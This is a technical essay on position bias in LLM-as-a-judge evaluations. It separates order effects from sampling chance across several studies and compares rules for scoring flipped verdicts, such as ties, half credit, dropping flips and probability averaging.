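An even split of flips between the two slots is much weaker evidence than an uneven one, because position effects in opposite directions can cancel out. In the test by Lukassen and colleagues, Perplexity Decider changed 8 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but an answer's share of wins was the same in either slot to the nearest percentage point. Since this judge never changed a verdict on a repeat, its flips must come from the order, with some pairs favouring the first slot and about as many favouring the second. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, moving an answer to the second slot lowered its share of wins by around 40 percentage points, so nearly all the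 flips beyond chance favoured the first slot.

A single judge's lean can also change between tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) used Jev to compare pairs in replications of political science studies. Jev's flip rate was 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first, it leaned towards the second-listed statement by about 0.036 on the probability scale, while in the second its lean was only 0.003. When the researchers resent 493 identical requests, 98.6% gave the same winner, so chance explains little of either flip rate. Net lean alone would have suggested that position mattered only in the first study.

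### What temperature zero changes

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. People often set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts reproducible. This removes most of the chance from a flip rate, but it doesn't remove position bias. Llama-3.1-8B was running at temperature zero when it chose by position on nearly all the equal pairs that Usami and colleagues gave it. Norman and colleagues also found judges that reliably repeat their verdicts but choose by position.

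Setting the temperature to zero can make a slot effect look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a judge outputs only its verdict and, when sampled at a higher temperature, picks X 90% of the time from the first slot and 60% from the second. At temperature zero it always picks X, because X is the more probable choice in both orders, and this hides the slot effect of 30 percentage points. If the rates are instead 60% and 40%, the more probable choice changes with the order, so the judge flips every time even though the slot effect is only 20 points. The result is harder to predict for a judge that reasons before its verdict, because the most probable first sentence may lead to a verdict the judge would rarely reach otherwise.

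Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the chance either. Ayyagari ran four judges at temperature zero, with the model version fixed, and repeated every comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time. The rate was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The order of the answers never changed in these runs, so position can't have caused the differences. The study didn't isolate the cause, but likely sources are rounding differences when a server processes many requests together and, in some models, routing that depends on what else is in the batch.

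In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari also repeated both orders ten times, which is the right design for separating chance from position. The analysis compared how often each judge changed its verdict across repeats of the same order. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, which Ayyagari took as evidence against position bias on that pair of models.

The inference doesn't hold. If X won 90% of the time from the first slot and 10% from the second, repeat runs would disagree 18% of the time in either order, yet the judge would still follow the slot on most swaps. The pilot has better evidence in its overall results. The same model won in both orders on all ten runs, which shows that position didn't outweigh the difference between the two models. But those models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, and as Ayyagari acknowledges, a clear difference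 in quality could hide a slot effect on closer pairs. Comparing verdicts on each prompt across the two orders would have measured the slot effect directly.

### When random order mixes the two

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, illustrates how hard it is to separate chance from position afterwards. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared answers to 29 tasks, from maths and coding to ethics and role play. One answer to each task came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Each judge compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the order drawn at random each time, and also scored each answer alone 50 times.

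Yagubyan measures instability as the share of trials that disagree with the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall, but varied widely by task. The medians were only 4% and 6%, while each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. The highest rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task where its most common verdict was a tie.

The chance that two trials disagree is higher than the instability. If a judge picks X in 70% of trials, its instability is 30%, but two randomly chosen trials disagree 42% of the time. The published figures for each task imply that two trials by GPT-4o-mini would disagree at least about 18% of the time, compared with an instability of 13.3%.

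The larger problem is that the order was random, so the 13.6% mixes chance with position whether "A" in the results means an answer or a slot. If it means an answer, a judge that always picks the same slot would switch between A and B as the order changed, and its instability would be about 50% even though its choices involved no chance. If it means a slot, the same judge would look perfectly stable, and one that always preferred the same answer would seem to choose at random.

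The paper uses "A" in both senses. In its position-bias results, it defines A as the answer that comes first, and reports that A won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as judge (72%, p = 0.024) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (59%, not significant). But in its discussion of limitations, it says that A was GPT-4o-mini's answer, and that the judge's preference for its own answers might partly explain the 72%. If the order was properly random, that explanation makes sense only if A means GPT-4o-mini's answer rather than whichever answer came first.

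The results for individual tasks also fit that reading better. On six tasks, each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 trials, and the two judges agreed, choosing A on five tasks and B on the other. Two judges who preferred the same answer on each task would produce this pattern. If A meant the first slot, both judges would have had to ignore the content completely on all six tasks, and to favour the second slot on the same one. So the 72% may just reflect how often the judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers, and probably doesn't measure position bias.

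Setting the temperature to zero reduced the instability to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, over ten trials per task. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small variations in the provider's computing. If the order was still random, position is at least as good an explanation. One task reached exactly 50% instability with GPT-4.1-mini. A judge that always chose the same slot would produce that rate if five of the ten trials used each order. Reporting the verdicts separately for each order would show whether position explains the remaining instability.

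So many verdicts may have been unsteady because the judges gave the two answers similar scores when rating them separately. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. Scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points between trials. However, both sets of answers averaged above 9, which left little room on the scale for a difference to show, so a small gap doesn't prove that the answers were equally good.

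Yagubyan also estimated how many trials a majority vote needs, using trials in both orders. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 trials to reach 95%. Running 11 trials in one fixed order would also give a stable verdict, but that verdict could reflect position bias.

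## How strong are position effects in current judges?

In one 2026 test, swapping the answers changed 11% of GPT-5.4's verdicts. In another that year, the model flipped on 66% of the pairs it decided. The tests used nominally the same model but differed in almost everything else, most importantly in how closely matched the two answers were. A model's position bias is therefore a range rather than a single level.

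### Twenty-one judges on standard benchmarks

The 11% figure comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human verdicts), JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench. All the judges ran at temperature zero.

On MT-Bench, net position bias (how far the first-slot rate is from one half) ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and cheap models tended to have more bias, but there were many exceptions. GPT-5.4 had a net bias of 0.083, higher than the two-year-old GPT-4o (0.045) and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.013).

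For 17 of the judges, the researchers also repeated each order three to five times and published the "flip rate", their term for the share of verdicts that changed in any way after a swap. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, compared with 25% to 50% in earlier studies they cite.

The repeats allow a rough check on chance. Norman and colleagues report how often a judge's individual verdicts match its most common verdict on the same pair. If 1% of verdicts don't match, two repeats can disagree at most 2% of the time, so doubling the mismatch gives a ceiling on what chance could contribute. Here are seven of the judges, with that ceiling added:

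| Judge | Net bias (MT-Bench) | Changed on swap (MT-Bench) | Ceiling for chance | Changed on swap (JudgeBench) | Ceiling for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 1.2% | 21.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 5.0% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
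| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 11.4% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

If each rate is based on one run per order, chance alone could account for every verdict that Claude Opus 4.6 changed, but almost none of those that Qwen changed. For GPT-5.4, chance would leave at least four percentage points of the 11% rate unexplained.

Qwen and MiniMax M2.7 changed nearly the same share of verdicts on MT-Bench, but Qwen's net bias is almost ten times as large. More of MiniMax's changes may be due to chance, and any position effects it has must largely cancel out across pairs.

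The rate was usually higher on the harder benchmark. It rose by at least half for ten of the 17 judges, and it tripled for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. It fell for four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two also agreed most often with JudgeBench's correct answers, so the harder items may not have been hard for them.

### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high reliability and strong bias the "consistency–bias paradox", but the two are compatible, since a judge that chooses by position gives the same verdict on every rerun.

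I would put less weight on the 0.192, though. When a judge has to pick a winner, its net bias can't exceed half its flip rate, because each flip moves the first-slot rate by only half a pair, even if every flip favors the same slot. Qwen changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so its net bias should be at most about 0.095, half the published figure. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit, including GPT-5.4. The bias figures come from separate runs, but judges this repeatable shouldn't differ so much between runs.

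Ties are the likely explanation, since MT-Bench allows them, and the paper doesn't specify how the bias formula treats them. There are two possibilities:

- If the formula leaves ties out, the bias is a share of a smaller number of verdicts, which makes it larger. Qwen would have to tie on about half of all pairs to reach 0.192 this way.
- If the formula keeps ties in the total, a judge can score badly without favouring either slot. Suppose it declares a tie in 38% of its verdicts and splits the rest evenly. The first slot then wins 31% of the time, which is 0.19 away from one half.

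The paradox doesn't depend on how this turns out, because it also appears without the bias formula. On JudgeBench, Qwen changed 37% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped and at most 3% when the same order was repeated.

Norman and colleagues recommend checking that any judge with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 also has a net bias below 0.10. That's a sensible minimum, but passing it can be falsely reassuring. GPT-4o-mini passes on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.959 and a net bias of 0.047, but it changed 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

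### Near-identical stories

The 66% comes from a much more demanding test. Lech Mazur (2026) gave judges two lightly edited versions of the same story, then gave them the same pair in the opposite order. When the benchmark launched in April, the median judge flipped on 45% of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 was the worst.

The median fell to 41.3% as the benchmark grew to 36 models, tested on 193 pairs of stories. Judges chose the story shown first 64.3% of the time, and being shown first added an average of 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Two edits of one story may differ in quality by less than that, in which case the order decides the winner.

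These figures also roughly indicate which way the flips went. The share of pairs with first-first flips minus the share with second-second flips is about twice the first-slot excess, so an excess of 14.3 points means a difference of about 28.6 points. A judge with exactly these figures would have 35 first-first flips and 6 second-second flips in every 100 pairs, so about 85% of its flips would go to the first slot.

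Individual judges can be far from this average. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 favoured the first slot in nearly all of its flips, while Qwen3.5-122B flipped in both directions. By the same arithmetic, a judge that flips on 66 pairs in 100 has a first-slot rate of 83% if every flip favours the first slot, but only 50% if the flips split evenly. GPT-5.4's first-slot rate therefore shows the position effect, while Qwen3.5-122B's would understate it.

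### Why the same model gets such different results

The main reason for the gap between 11% and 66% is probably how close the answers are in quality. The best evidence comes from a third study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which varied this closeness while keeping the judges and questions the same. For each of 650 questions, 13 models compared every pair of six answers in both orders. The six answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

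The table shows the share of pairs on which the verdict changed after the swap, counting one-sided ties as changes:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every model became much less consistent on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest net bias in the survey by Norman and colleagues, changed its verdict on a quarter of the close pairs.

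This result avoids the circularity of earlier work, which estimated quality gaps from judges' own verdicts or scores. Feng and colleagues used a separate reward model (a model trained to score answers) to confirm that the answers in the hard set were closer in quality. Human annotators also took longer on the hard set, at 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3. When a different model wrote the hard answers, the rate for the judge they retested barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%.

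For the human figures, the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The 33.2% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, and it can't show that humans have a position bias.

The models' figures include chance too, because the judges ran at their default temperatures. Feng and colleagues point out that their overall rates hardly changed over ten runs, but this doesn't rule chance out, because with almost 10,000 pairs, even a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have a very stable overall rate.

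Some of their inconsistency rates, however, are too high to be chance alone. With three possible verdicts, a judge that ignores the order gives two different verdicts at most two-thirds of the time, and only if all three are equally likely. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3%, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. Llama's rate is above two-thirds, so the order must have affected its verdicts. The other two rates could come from a mixture of chance and order effects.

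Three other differences separate the two GPT-5.4 results:

- **Ties.** MT-Bench lets a judge avoid a close call by declaring a tie, and a tie in both orders counts as a consistent verdict. Mazur's rate covers only decisive pairs, so undecided ones can't bring it down. If a judge has 60 stable ties, 20 stable preferences and 20 flips, its verdict changes on 20% of all pairs, but on 50% of the pairs it decided.
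- **Net bias or flips.** The headline figure for GPT-5.4 is a net bias of 0.083 in one study and a flip rate of 66% in the other. Comparing these directly exaggerates the gap. Even if all the flips went to the first slot, a 66% flip rate would be a net bias of 0.33, which is four times as large as 0.083 instead of eight.
- **Reasoning.** Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, including GPT-5.4. They wanted the judges to be comparable, and long reasoning can use up a judge's output allowance before it reaches a verdict. Mazur's results include GPT-5.4 with high reasoning.

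The evidence suggests that reasoning makes judges more consistent, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. When Feng and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it became somewhat more consistent. Having each judge write a rubric for the question before comparing any answers also cut inconsistency by 16%. Extra reasoning should therefore have reduced GPT-5.4's position effect on the stories, but it evidently didn't remove the effect on pairs that close.

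The survey can't settle whether reasoning reduces position bias, because its three "thinking" models ran with little or no reasoning. Norman and colleagues predicted that these models would have a net bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, and they concluded that a thinking architecture doesn't reliably reduce the bias. But GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran with their reasoning off, and Gemini was limited to 128 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word).

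### Which slot a judge favours

Most of the flips on Mazur's stories probably favoured the first slot, but judges don't always favour that slot. All three judges in *BayesJudge* leaned towards the second slot when they compared summaries of news articles, though to very different degrees.

The study estimates a position parameter, β, for each judge. Under its model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B are

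2θ + 2β when A comes first

2θ − 2β when A comes second

where θ is how strongly the content favours A. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of β but leaves θ alone, which is why the two orders together can separate position from preference and one order can't. If the answers are equally good, θ is zero and the odds of choosing the first slot are e²ᵝ. This turns the estimates into something easier to read:

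| Judge | β | Choices of the second slot between equal answers, ties aside |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 favors whichever summary comes second so strongly that the first has an even chance of winning only if the judge would prefer it at odds of 110 to 1 without the position effect.

Haiku is also the clearest case of a judge whose bias depends on the task. Its verdict changed on 908 of the 1,000 pairs of summaries, but on only 12.3% of pairs in MT-Bench and 16.4% in JudgeBench, according to Norman and colleagues. In Ayyagari's pilot, the same model won overall from either position when Haiku was the judge. The summaries may have been closer in quality, and the prompts were different, so it's hard to say what caused the difference. Testing Haiku on MT-Bench would not have shown how it would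 behave on summaries.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a strong lean towards the first slot for GPT-4o-mini, and significant position bias on 24 of its 29 questions. Neither result is good evidence against *BayesJudge*, because the "A" that *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts may stand for one model's answers instead of the first slot.

### Stronger judges flip less

More capable judges usually have lower flip rates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen model and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

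The survey by Norman and colleagues found the same pattern on JudgeBench. Of the 17 judges with published flip rates, the two that agreed most with the correct answers had rates of about 2%. The three that agreed least had the highest rates, between 25% and 38%.

Part of this relationship is automatic, because when a judge flips on a pair with one right answer, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A flip rate of 38% therefore limits a judge's average accuracy to 81%, even if it gets every other pair right. The correlation on LLMBar may also largely reflect a difference between Qwen and MiniMax, since the judges are four models from each family.

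MiniMax-M2.7, the latest of the four MiniMax releases, had the highest flip rate in the family, at 14.7%. A gap of three points could easily be noise on a benchmark of this size, but there is no sign of steady improvement across releases.

The study has no direct chance baseline for its swaps, but another of its experiments comes close. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge several times at temperature 0.7 and measured how strongly its errors were correlated from one sample to the next. For the Qwen models on LLMBar, the correlation was at least 0.944. With the smallest model's accuracy of 46.3%, two samples would disagree at most

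2 × 0.463 × 0.537 × (1 − 0.944) ≈ 2.8%

of the time. The swap test used a temperature of only 0.1, which should leave even less to chance, so nearly all of the 32% must come from the order. The MiniMax judges had correlations of about 0.7, and chance could explain more of their flips.

The smallest Qwen model had a bigger problem than position bias, though, which was choosing the worse answer in both orders. If its accuracy is about the same in both orders, the 32 pairs in every 100 that flipped contribute 16 correct verdicts in each order. The other 30 correct verdicts must come from the 68 pairs that didn't flip, so the model chose the worse answer in both orders on about 38 pairs.

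### The newest models

The most recent judges look much less sensitive to answer order on ordinary pairs. In the test by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 7 verdicts in 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even before subtracting the changes expected by chance.

Other biases can remain after position effects have become small. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rank one another's answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did, and the order of presentation didn't explain the difference. If a judge favours its own answer in either position, its preference doesn't change when the order is swapped, so the swap won't expose the bias.

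The low rates for the newest models also come from pairs in which one answer was already known to be preferred. GPT-5.4 changed about one verdict in ten on standard benchmarks, but it changed two-thirds of its verdicts on the pairs of near-identical stories it decided. Anyone using a newer judge on close pairs, such as when choosing between several answers from the same model, would need to run the swap test on similar pairs.

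## What happens when a flipped verdict is scored as a tie?

A win rate includes every pair, even those on which the judge picked a different winner in each order. Most evaluators score those pairs as ties. The effect on the win rate depends on how much credit a tie gets, so this choice may be less cautious than it sounds. The judge also may never have called the two answers equal.

### Where the rule comes from

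Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed two remedies for position bias. The "conservative" one runs every pair in both orders, gives an answer the win only if it wins both times, and scores inconsistent results as a tie. The "aggressive" one randomizes the order and relies on a large sample to average out the position bias. They used the conservative rule in their experiments.

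The judges of 2023 needed some such rule. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then ran three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
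| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Scoring flipped verdicts as ties would turn three-quarters of Claude-v1's results into ties. That's mostly reasonable here, because people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart either. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of pairs, so the rule changed very few results.

(Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining bias leaned towards the second slot. GPT-4 barely changed.)

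Scoring a flipped verdict as a tie is still standard advice. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or sending the case to a person. But Commey's sample code calls the judge only once, in a random order, so it can't detect a flip.

In another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer significant after a correction for testing 20 combinations of model and method.

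A gain like this depends on how often the humans declared ties. Soumik counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the human label exactly. When a judge flips on a pair where the human chose a winner, one of its two verdicts is right, so a single run scores one half on average, while a tie scores zero. If the human declared a tie, a single run scores zero and the tie scores one. Turning flips into ties therefore raises agreement only if humans called more than a third of the flipped pairs ties. On a benchmark where every pair has a winner, turning flips into ties can only lower agreement.

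### One set of verdicts, four win rates

Suppose a judge picks answer X 90% of the time when X comes first (p₁ = 0.9) and 50% of the time when it comes second (p₂ = 0.5). The prompt forbids ties, and the two calls are independent. In 100 swap tests, X should have 45 stable wins and 5 stable losses, and the other 50 should be flips.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Win rate for X |
|---|---|---|
| A flip counts as half a win | 45 + ½ × 50 | 70% |
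| Flips are dropped | 45 / (45 + 5) | 90% |
| Only stable wins count | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| One run in random order | (90% + 50%) / 2 | 70% on average |

The first and last rows match for a simple reason. When the judge must choose a winner, X wins two, one or none of the two runs. Averaging the runs gives X a score of 1, ½ or 0, which is exactly what half credit gives it. In symbols,

p₁p₂ + ½(p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂) = (p₁ + p₂)/2

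If a tie is worth half a win, the "conservative" rule of scoring a flipped verdict as a tie produces the same win rate as ignoring the flips and averaging all the verdicts. This holds for any set of two-way verdicts, because the counting argument doesn't require the calls to be independent.

The equality doesn't hold when the prompt allows ties. If X wins in one order and the judge declares a tie in the other, averaging gives X three-quarters of a win, but the rule gives it only half. A model with 40 such results in 100 pairs would have a win rate 10 points lower under the rule than under averaging.

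None of the four numbers is necessarily the judge's preference without position bias. The log-odds model from *BayesJudge* gives one estimate. The odds on X are 9 to 1 when X is in the first slot and 1 to 1 when it is in the second. Averaging them on the log scale gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Half credit gives a slightly lower figure because a slot effect pulls the average of the two probabilities towards 50%.

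Dropping the flipped verdicts overstates the judge's preference for X, because it multiplies the odds of picking X in the two orders and gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Multiplying cancels the slot effect but counts the preference twice. A judge with no position bias that picked X 75% of the time from either slot would also score 90%, because this rule keeps only the cases where two noisy verdicts happened to agree.

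For a single match-up, half credit and dropping always agree on which model is ahead, since both put X above 50% exactly when it has more stable wins than stable losses. They can still rank several models differently. Here are three invented models, each compared with the same baseline on 100 questions:

| Model | Stable wins | Stable losses | Flips | Half credit | Flips dropped | Stable wins only |
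|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| N | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65% | 67% | 60% |
| P | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

M comes second under half credit, first if the flips are dropped, and last if only stable wins count.

Dropping ties can also make an inconsistent judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with human voters on about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. With inconsistent verdicts scored as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. When the researchers left out every vote where the judge's or the human's verdict counted as a tie, agreement rose to 87%, 83% and 84%. The judges look almost equally good on this measure, but GPT-4's figure covers 1,944 votes and Claude's only 1,475.

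The study's best-known result, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, also leaves out ties. On the first turn of MT-Bench, agreement was 85% on the 859 votes without a tie and 66% on all 1,343 votes. Chance agreement is lower in the full set (33% instead of 50%), so the drop exaggerates how much worse GPT-4 did. Still, the 85% doesn't describe how GPT-4 would do on a new pair, because it excludes more than a third of the votes.

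### What the tie label hides

Li and colleagues take a flip scored as a tie to mean that the judge can't confidently tell which answer is better. That is fair for a judge with a small slot effect, which could overturn only a weak preference. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, the slot effect could overturn even a very strong preference, so we can learn almost nothing from the model's flips about whether the summaries were equally good.

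When flipped verdicts are scored as ties, a judge that always picks the first slot and a judge that finds every pair equal both produce only ties, so the win rate can't distinguish them. The extra ties also give the weaker answer credit, which can look like leniency.

Most of the ties in a recent study came from this kind of disagreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare the answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles, in both orders. They entered a tie if the two runs named different winners or if either run was a tie. Their consistency rate includes ties in both orders, and so does their tie rate, so the two rates add up to 100% plus the share of stable ties. Subtracting gives the following:

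| Judge | Ties entered | Verdict changed with the order | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3% | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9% | 14.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

More than 90% of each judge's entered ties came from pairs on which the two orders disagreed. A reader who saw only the tie rate might think that GPT-6 Luna considered a fifth of the pairs equal, when it did so in both orders on about one pair in 170. (The published rates don't show how many of the changes were full flips and how many were one-sided ties.)

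A judge with fewer ties isn't necessarily better. Haiku had more ties than Opus, but its ranking of the nine models was closer to the human ranking.

Scoring flips as ties can create contradictions that aren't in the judge's preferences. Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge picks the answer in the first slot unless the other is better by more than 1.5 points. Its verdict flips on 2 against 1 and on 1 against 0, but it consistently prefers 2 to 0. After scoring, the best answer ties with the middle one and the middle one ties with the worst, but the best beats the worst. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes this pattern as a common inconsistency and attributes it partly to ambiguous ties. The judge in this example has a coherent ranking, but the slot effect hides it whenever two answers are close.

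### Alternatives to entering a tie

An alternative that takes no extra calls is to record flips as "inconsistent", separately from ties. Anyone can still apply half credit or drop the flips later. But the label doesn't explain why a pair flipped, and a ranking still needs some value for that pair.

Rerunning each order and taking the majority verdict can help explain a flip, because it makes chance flips rarer and slot-driven flips more consistent. A judge that picks answer X 70% of the time in either slot flips on 42% of single-run tests by chance alone. With five runs per order, the rate falls to 27%, and with 11 it falls to 14%. If the judge instead picks X 90% of the time in the first slot and 30% in the second, it flips on 66% of single-run tests but 92% of tests with 11 runs per order.

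The number of reruns should be fixed in advance, because rerunning a flipped pair until the two orders agree is the same as dropping flips. In the example with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.5, X would eventually win 90% of the time.

Reruns don't help with every judge. Han and Kim ran both orders three times on 500 of their battles. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the same final result all three times on every valid battle, so rerunning would probably not have resolved its ties. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna's result changed at least once on 19% of them. Reruns would also be unlikely to help with Qwen 3 8B, which Norman and colleagues found almost perfectly repeatable but strongly affected by order.

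Human review adds evidence that doesn't depend on the model judge, but it costs more. Human judges in the MT-Bench study earned $20 for judging 20 questions. At that rate, one human opinion on each order-sensitive battle in Han and Kim's sample would cost about $420 for Opus and $860 for Luna. One opinion may not settle a close pair, because the human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other only 63% of the time when ties counted. Reviewing only the flips also misses mistakes the model makes in both orders, so it makes sense to check a sample of verdicts that didn't flip too.

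**Averaging probabilities** keeps information that a verdict throws away. Many models can return the probability of each allowed verdict along with the verdict itself. Consider two pairs, judged at temperature zero:

| Pair | Probability of X when first | Probability of X when second | Verdicts | Flip scored as a tie | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | X, then Y | 0.5 | 0.70 |
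| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | X, then Y | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Both pairs are first-first flips, so the rule scores both as ties, but the probabilities show that the judge leans towards X in the first pair and Y in the second. *TrustJudge* combines probabilities from both orders in this way to avoid contradictory rankings. The average alone doesn't show the slot effect, since 0.95 and 0.45 have the same mean as 0.70 and 0.70. The difference between the orders is therefore worth recording too.

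Some evidence suggests that this makes the second call more worthwhile. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that, for stronger judges, running both orders reduced position bias more than random order did, by 17% to 44%, when preferences were continuous values. It also found that position bias isn't the only cause of circular rankings, so averaging the orders won't remove all of them.

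Some providers don't return probabilities. If a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, that reasoning may already determine the winner, in which case the probability is close to 0 or 1 and adds little information.

Graded verdicts are a substitute. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from +2 if the first answer is much better to −2 if the second is. If q is the judge's preference for an answer and b its preference for the first slot, then

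score with the answer first = q + b

score with the answer second = −q + b

Half the difference between the scores is therefore q, the judge's preference for A, and half their sum is b, the slot effect. Suppose a judge calls A "much better" when A is first and B "slightly better" when B is first. The scores are +2 and +1, so q = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The slot effect is large enough to flip the verdict, but the judge still slightly prefers A, and scoring the flip as an ordinary tie would lose that preference.

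This method assumes equal steps on the scale, and it can fail at the ends. If q is 1 and b is 2, the first score should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. The second score is 1, so the estimate of q is 0.5, half its true value.

### Choosing a rule for the job

To rank models, I would give each model half credit for a flipped verdict, or average the judge's probabilities over both orders if they are available. Each model then appears equally often in each slot, and close questions still count. This takes two calls per pair. If the judge must pick a winner, random order gives the same expected win rate with one call. An evaluator with plenty of questions could then judge twice as many for the same money, but would no longer see which pairs flip. Under either method, a strong slot effect pushes every model's win rate towards 50%, so a five-point gap from one judge may reflect a larger difference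 between models than the same gap from another.

Dropping flipped pairs is more defensible when labelling training data, because a preference label has to identify a better answer and a wrong label may do more harm than a missing one. Li and colleagues note that developers widely use the swap to produce more accurate training signals. But dropping flips skews the dataset. In the MT-Bench study, judging was consistent on 86% of coding pairs and only 42% of writing pairs, so a dataset that began with equal numbers of each would end up about two-thirds coding. It would also lose many of its closest pairs, which a model may need to learn fine distinctions. Developers can correct the mix by collecting more writing pairs, or they can keep the flipped pairs and train on the averaged probability instead of a firm label.

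Counting **only stable wins** suits a decision where a false win would do a lot of harm, such as replacing a system that already works. The result should be compared with the share of stable losses, not with 50%. In the example, X's 45% is below half but far above its 5% of stable losses.

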